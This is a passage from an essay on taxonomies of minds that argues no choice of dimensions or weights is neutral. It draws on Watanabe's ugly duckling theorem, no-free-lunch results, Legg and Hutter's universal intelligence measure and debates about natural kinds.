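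Zhou and colleagues may still be right to use 18 scales despite the common factor. One number may be enough to rank models overall, but it can't predict which questions a model will miss, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The researchers' successful predictions don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities, though. Even if models differed only in overall strength, ratings of the questions would still show which ones were hard, and the researchers report that six of the scales predict about as well as all 18.

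A model that outscores another on one ability can score below it on a second, which is better evidence that the abilities are separate. Large models did best on knowledge, while training models to reason step by step improved logic, even in quite small models. This is harder to explain with a single underlying ability.

These factor analyses cover only language models, which is their main limitation for a taxonomy of all minds. Language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so a common factor among them is more like one found among pigeons than one shared by pigeons, people and machines. To look for a factor shared by all three, researchers would need tests that all three could take.

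## Can any set of dimensions be neutral?

The result of a factor analysis depends on which tests and models people choose, just as every other scheme so far has depended on their choice of dimensions, units or weights. We could try to avoid choosing by including everything and treating it all equally. Several theorems describe what happens when we do this with properties, tasks or environments.

### Counting every property

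In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the "theorem of the ugly duckling". If we measure the similarity of two things by how many properties they share, and count every possible property equally, then an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The proof only requires counting. We can treat every possible selection from a human, an octopus and a language model as a property. Each mind is either in a selection or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties.

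| Minds that have the property | Example |
|---|---|
| None of them | Is a teapot |
| Human | Has bones |
| Octopus | Has eight arms |
| Language model | Runs on computer chips |
| Human and octopus | Has to eat |
| Human and language model | Uses language |
| Octopus and language model | Has no bones |
| All three | Takes in information |

The human and the octopus share two properties, having to eat and taking in information. Every other pair also shares two properties, one that only that pair has and the one that all three have.

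In general, *n* minds have 2<sup>*n*</sup> properties between them. A property that two minds share must include both, but each of the other *n* − 2 minds can be in or out, so every pair shares 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> properties. If we add a chimpanzee, every pair shares four properties, so a human has as much in common with the language model as with the chimpanzee.

Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives a version that starts from descriptions instead of groups. A die can land in six ways, and any combination of these is a description, such as "even" or "less than three", which makes 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 descriptions. Any two different results share 16 of them. If we measure how much two different things resemble each other by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has, the answer is always one third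 when the number of properties is finite. Blumson calls this conclusion "barely believable" and looks for the assumption that leads to it.

Which dimensions seem basic depends on the vocabulary we start with. This is a problem if we try to avoid counting every combination of properties by using a few basic dimensions and ignoring odd properties such as having no bones. Suppose one researcher records whether a mind uses language and whether it has a body. Another records whether it uses language and whether it has "match", which means having both language and a body or neither. Each researcher can work out the other's records, so they have the same information.

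| Pair | Agreements on language and body | Agreements on language and match |
|---|---|---|
| Human and octopus | 1 | 0 |
| Human and language model | 1 | 1 |
| Octopus and language model | 0 | 1 |

The octopus is closer to the human in the first vocabulary and closer to the language model in the second. "Match" sounds contrived because we define it in terms of bodies. Someone who grew up using "match" would have to define a body just as indirectly, as what a mind has if it has both language and match or neither.

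### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count as Watanabe in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar means very little until someone specifies in what respect. In his example, a spectator at an airport might group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner, and none of them would be wrong.

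Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who, writing about biodiversity, called classification by overall similarity "hopeless". If any characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are equally alike. The same problem affects attempts to measure how familiar a mind is overall, and it supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that composite scores for intelligence are arbitrary.

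Watanabe's theorem rules out a measure of overall similarity that counts everything equally. We can still compare minds on chosen dimensions. An octopus and a human, for example, can differ in memory span by a definite amount, however many other properties they share. But the theorem gives no help in choosing those dimensions.

### Averaging over every task

A test designer cannot rank search methods fairly by testing them on every possible problem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that any two search methods perform equally when their results are averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better than another on one class of problems does worse on a different class.

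For example, an animal can lift two of three cups, each of which may hide a nut. Two strategies both start with the left cup. A "clumper" expects nuts to be close together, so it tries the middle cup next if it found a nut and the right cup if it didn't. A "contrarian" does the opposite.

| Cups with nuts | Clumper finds | Contrarian finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 |
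| Middle and right | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | 1 | 2 |
| Left and middle | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Each strategy finds one nut on average. After the animal has lifted the left cup, four of the eight arrangements fit what it has seen. Two of those four have a nut in the middle and two have one on the right, so the animal learns nothing about the other cups from the first. The same reasoning applies to any number of cups and to much cleverer strategies.

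The theorem assumes that a strategy never tries the same place twice. *Social Algorithms* (2018) notes that real search methods may break this condition. An animal that forgets where it has looked and lifts the left cup twice finds only half a nut on average, and it never finds more than an animal that goes on to the middle cup. So remembering which places it has searched helps an animal even when we average over every arrangement. *Social Algorithms* also cites later work in which Wolpert and Macready found that some methods can be better than others under co-evolution.

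The assumption that all arrangements are equally likely matters more. If nuts always fall in pairs under neighbouring cups, only two arrangements are possible, and the clumper finds 1.5 nuts on average while the contrarian finds one.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an exact condition for when all methods perform equally over a finite set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the contents of the places in any problem must always produce a problem in the set. The set of arrangements with exactly one nut meets this condition, and both strategies find two nuts in total over its three arrangements. The set of neighbouring pairs doesn't, because shuffling can separate the nuts. Only 15 of the 255 sets containing one or more of the eight arrangements meet the condition, and the proportion is far smaller with more cups. Igel and Toussaint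 conclude that sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

Real environments are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Nuts stay where a squirrel buries them, and a tree that had fruit yesterday will probably have some today. If environments were a uniform sample, an animal's experience would be no guide to places it hadn't tried, and learning would be useless. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a raven and a goldfish are equally good at solving the problems either actually meets.

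A test that gave equal weight to every possible problem couldn't compare minds neutrally, because all minds that don't repeat themselves would get the same score. To tell them apart, a designer has to decide which regularities the problems should have, and these differ between environments such as a forest, a coral reef and a library.

### Giving simple environments more weight

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without relying on any species or culture. They took an idea they found common to psychologists' definitions, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula.

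In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's score |
| *π* | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
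| *μ* | One environment, including what it rewards |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(*μ*) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Σ | The sum over all these environments |

The term 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit in the environment's program. A three-bit program gives a weight of 1/8, and a ten-bit program gives 1/1,024. If an agent's expected reward is half the maximum in the first environment and the full maximum in the second, the first adds 0.0625 to its score and the second adds about 0.001.

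Some environments have to count for more than others, because equal positive weights on infinitely many of them would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that prefers simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so this weighting raises the scores of agents that use the razor.

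Under this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

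The definition also avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, which requires all problems to be equally likely. Legg and Hutter call it "in no way anthropocentric", and Legg and Veness (2011) describe it the same way in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It has no list of human abilities and no human baseline. But no program can calculate *K* for every environment, so the definition isn't a practical test. Legg and Veness tried to approximate the measure.

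Preferring simplicity is still a choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a game in which the razor fails. A questioner lays out twenty banknotes and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player will be answering "yes", but for that one the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter would still call "yes" the intelligent answer, since a good measure should reward what is likely to work given what the player knows.

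That is reasonable, but it assumes that simple patterns usually continue. It also gives any one real habitat negligible weight. A program that described a forest in enough detail for a raven to live there would be enormously long, so skill in that forest would add almost nothing to the raven's score.

### How simplicity depends on the machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* is always relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, a dark cave and a library, and that a bat earns the full reward of 1 in the cave and nothing in the library, while a text-reading program does the reverse.

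| | Length of cave program | Length of library program | Bat's score | Text reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 5 bits | 8 bits | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| Second machine | 9 bits | 4 bits | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Changing the machine reverses the ranking, much as changing the weights did for the three invented minds X, Y and Z.

A translating program lets one machine run programs written for another, so changing the machine can raise an environment's complexity by at most the length of the translator. But even a 20-bit translator allows the environment's weight to fall by a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that agents' relative scores could change with the machine, but they hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

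Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and found that the effect could be as large as possible. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It uses the same kind of simplicity weights to judge which environment it is probably in. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it gets the highest possible score if its weights and the scoring weights come from the same machine.

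To make AIXI fail, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the first action permanently determines the rewards. AIXI's preferred first action leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and any other leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. They choose a reference machine on which this environment is extremely simple. If the environment has 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

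With a suitable reference machine, the same method can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run as close to the maximum as we like. This includes an agent that does nothing, because the machine can favour an environment that permanently gives the lowest reward to any agent that acts. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever choose differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Even the animal that lifts the same cup twice does better in an environment that punishes curiosity. Adding dimensions to a comparison makes dominance rarer, and it disappears when every computable environment is a dimension.

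The reference machines in these proofs are extremely contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stable set of weights he needed doesn't exist. Another approach is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

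The results also rely on traps from which an agent can't recover. In one class of environments where agents can always recover from their mistakes, an agent like AIXI eventually performs as well as possible, provided it cares enough about the distant future. The results would therefore matter less to a taxonomy that measured only what minds can learn in the long run. But such a taxonomy would be of limited use for animals, since a predator may kill an animal before it has time to learn.

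### Whether all choices are equally good

Although these theorems imply that no choice of dimensions or weights is neutral, some choices can still be better than others. The theorems remove one possible justification for a scheme, that it treats everything equally, but there could be others. For example, in an orchard where nuts fall in pairs, the clumper finds more than the contrarian, so a test that ranks the clumper higher there is more accurate than one that ranks it lower.

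Leike and Hutter, who proved some of these theorems, call AIXI a "relative theory" but think it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Anyone who wants to use it only has to give a reason for choosing a particular machine.

### Natural kinds

Many philosophers think that nature supplies a reason of this sort, because some properties mark real divisions in the world and others are just combinations of words. David Lewis gives the example of physics, which has a short list of fundamental properties such as mass and charge. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra replies to Watanabe that the theorem includes properties such as being either red or not square, which are not natural and shouldn't count towards resemblance.

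Blumson sympathises with the aim but finds it surprisingly hard to write down a rule that achieves it. Mass and charge are little help in comparing an octopus with a human, since these are not usually the respects in which large objects resemble each other. The other rules he tries give the same degree of resemblance for every pair of different things:

- If we drop properties that nothing has, we lose only "is a teapot" from the earlier table, and each pair still has a resemblance of one third.
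- If we keep only the most specific properties, each mind has exactly one, which it shares with no other mind, so every pair has a resemblance of zero.
- David Armstrong allows properties joined by "and" but not by "or". But "uses language" is logically equivalent to "uses language, or uses language and has a body". Applied consistently, his rules leave each thing with at most one property, and every pair again has a resemblance of zero.

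Blumson prefers to keep every property but weight them differently. A property made by joining two others with "and" should count at least as much as either of them, and one made with "or" should count no more than either. "Hunts and has eyes" would then count at least as much as "hunts", and "hunts or runs on computer chips" would count no more than "hunts". This makes similarity meaningful again but leaves most of the weights undecided. Lewis thought the weights reflect how natural a property is, whereas Goodman thought they reflect what matters to us.

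Even objective weights might not settle every comparison between minds. *Objective overall resemblance* (2025) proposes an account of objective resemblance and notes that it arguably makes many things, possibly all, incomparable. There might then be no fact about whether a human is more like an octopus or a language model, even if nature has real divisions.

I think the best argument for natural kinds is that some classifications support many more predictions than others. A biologist who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can expect it to have hair and feed its young on milk. Learning that it is either a mammal or heavier than a kilogram supports very few predictions. A kind of mind could be natural in the same way if one cause produced many of its features. Language models might form such a kind, because training on similar text gives them similar strengths and weaknesses.

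### The sceptic's answer

A sceptic can reply that even successful predictions don't show which properties are natural. Goodman's most famous example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains, uses the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is observed before a certain future time and is green, or if it is not observed by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that time.

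The same trick works with minds. If a crow has solved every puzzle so far, its record fits both "skilled" and "skilled until Friday and helpless afterwards". The second description is more complicated in our language because it has to mention a date. But someone whose language had a single word for it, and another for "helpless until Friday and skilled afterwards", would have to mention the date to explain what we mean by "skilled". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats his ugly duckling and Goodman's emeralds as examples of the same type of relativity. The reference machine raises a similar problem, since it also makes simplicity depend on a language.

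The sceptic is right that evidence and logic alone can't show that our usual categories are the natural ones, but this is true of every subject, from emeralds to minds. Anyone who expects the next emerald to be green already accepts that some categories are better guides than others. They have no special reason to be more sceptical about a taxonomy of minds, although they might well have less evidence for one.

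### Criteria for choosing a scheme

We can compare schemes without settling whether natural kinds exist. One test is how well a scheme predicts behaviour that was not used to build it. Legg and Hutter point out that psychologists already expect intelligence tests to predict things such as later academic performance.

This test counts against "match". A scheme based on language and match puts the octopus closer to the language model than to the human, so we would expect the octopus to share more of its other features with the model. But an octopus eats, ages and can die of an injury, as humans do, and nobody can copy it or restore it from a backup. Demand scales do better, since they helped predict which unfamiliar questions a language model would answer correctly. Someone still has to choose which behaviour to predict, and a scheme that predicts exam results might be useless for predicting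 foraging. The test should therefore include behaviour from several ways of life.

Another test is whether the results hold under reasonable changes to the tasks or weights. In the earlier example with invented scores, X beats Y under every set of positive weights. If we count every set of weights equally, X beats Z under 25/56 of them (about 45%). A careful report would state the first result firmly and treat the second as undecided. Counting all sets equally is also a choice, but the difference between 100% and 45% is large enough that many other choices would lead to the same advice.

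Stability isn't enough, because a taxonomy that ranked minds by body weight would be very stable but reveal almost nothing about how they think. Capping scores at the human level can also make a ranking stable, but it hides anything other minds do better than humans.

For this reason a scheme should also have room for abilities that humans lack. Legg and Hutter's definition has this room because it defines intelligence by its effects and allows that capacities unknown in humans could produce them. A scheme with a fixed list of dimensions has to add new ones, but if it accepted every proposal, all pairs of minds would be equally alike, as in Watanabe's scheme. A sensible rule would be to add a dimension when it improves predictions for at least some minds.

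Finally, a scheme should suit a purpose that its designers have declared, preferably before they see the results. Goodman's pilot is right to sort luggage by weight, and an employer who wants to know whether a machine can take over a person's job is right to compare it with people. The same comparison would be a poor way to decide whether an octopus needs protection from pain. Declaring the purpose makes it easier to notice when someone uses a scheme for something else. But a scheme can suit its declared purpose well even when that purpose is bad, such as excusing cruelty to every animal except pets.

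These criteria can conflict, and nobody has a neutral way to weigh them. A scheme with a few broad dimensions may be more stable than one with fifty, but it will probably have less room for unusual minds. Some decisions are still easy. For example, it is better to record scores above the human level than to cap them, because anyone can calculate capped scores from full ones, but not the reverse.
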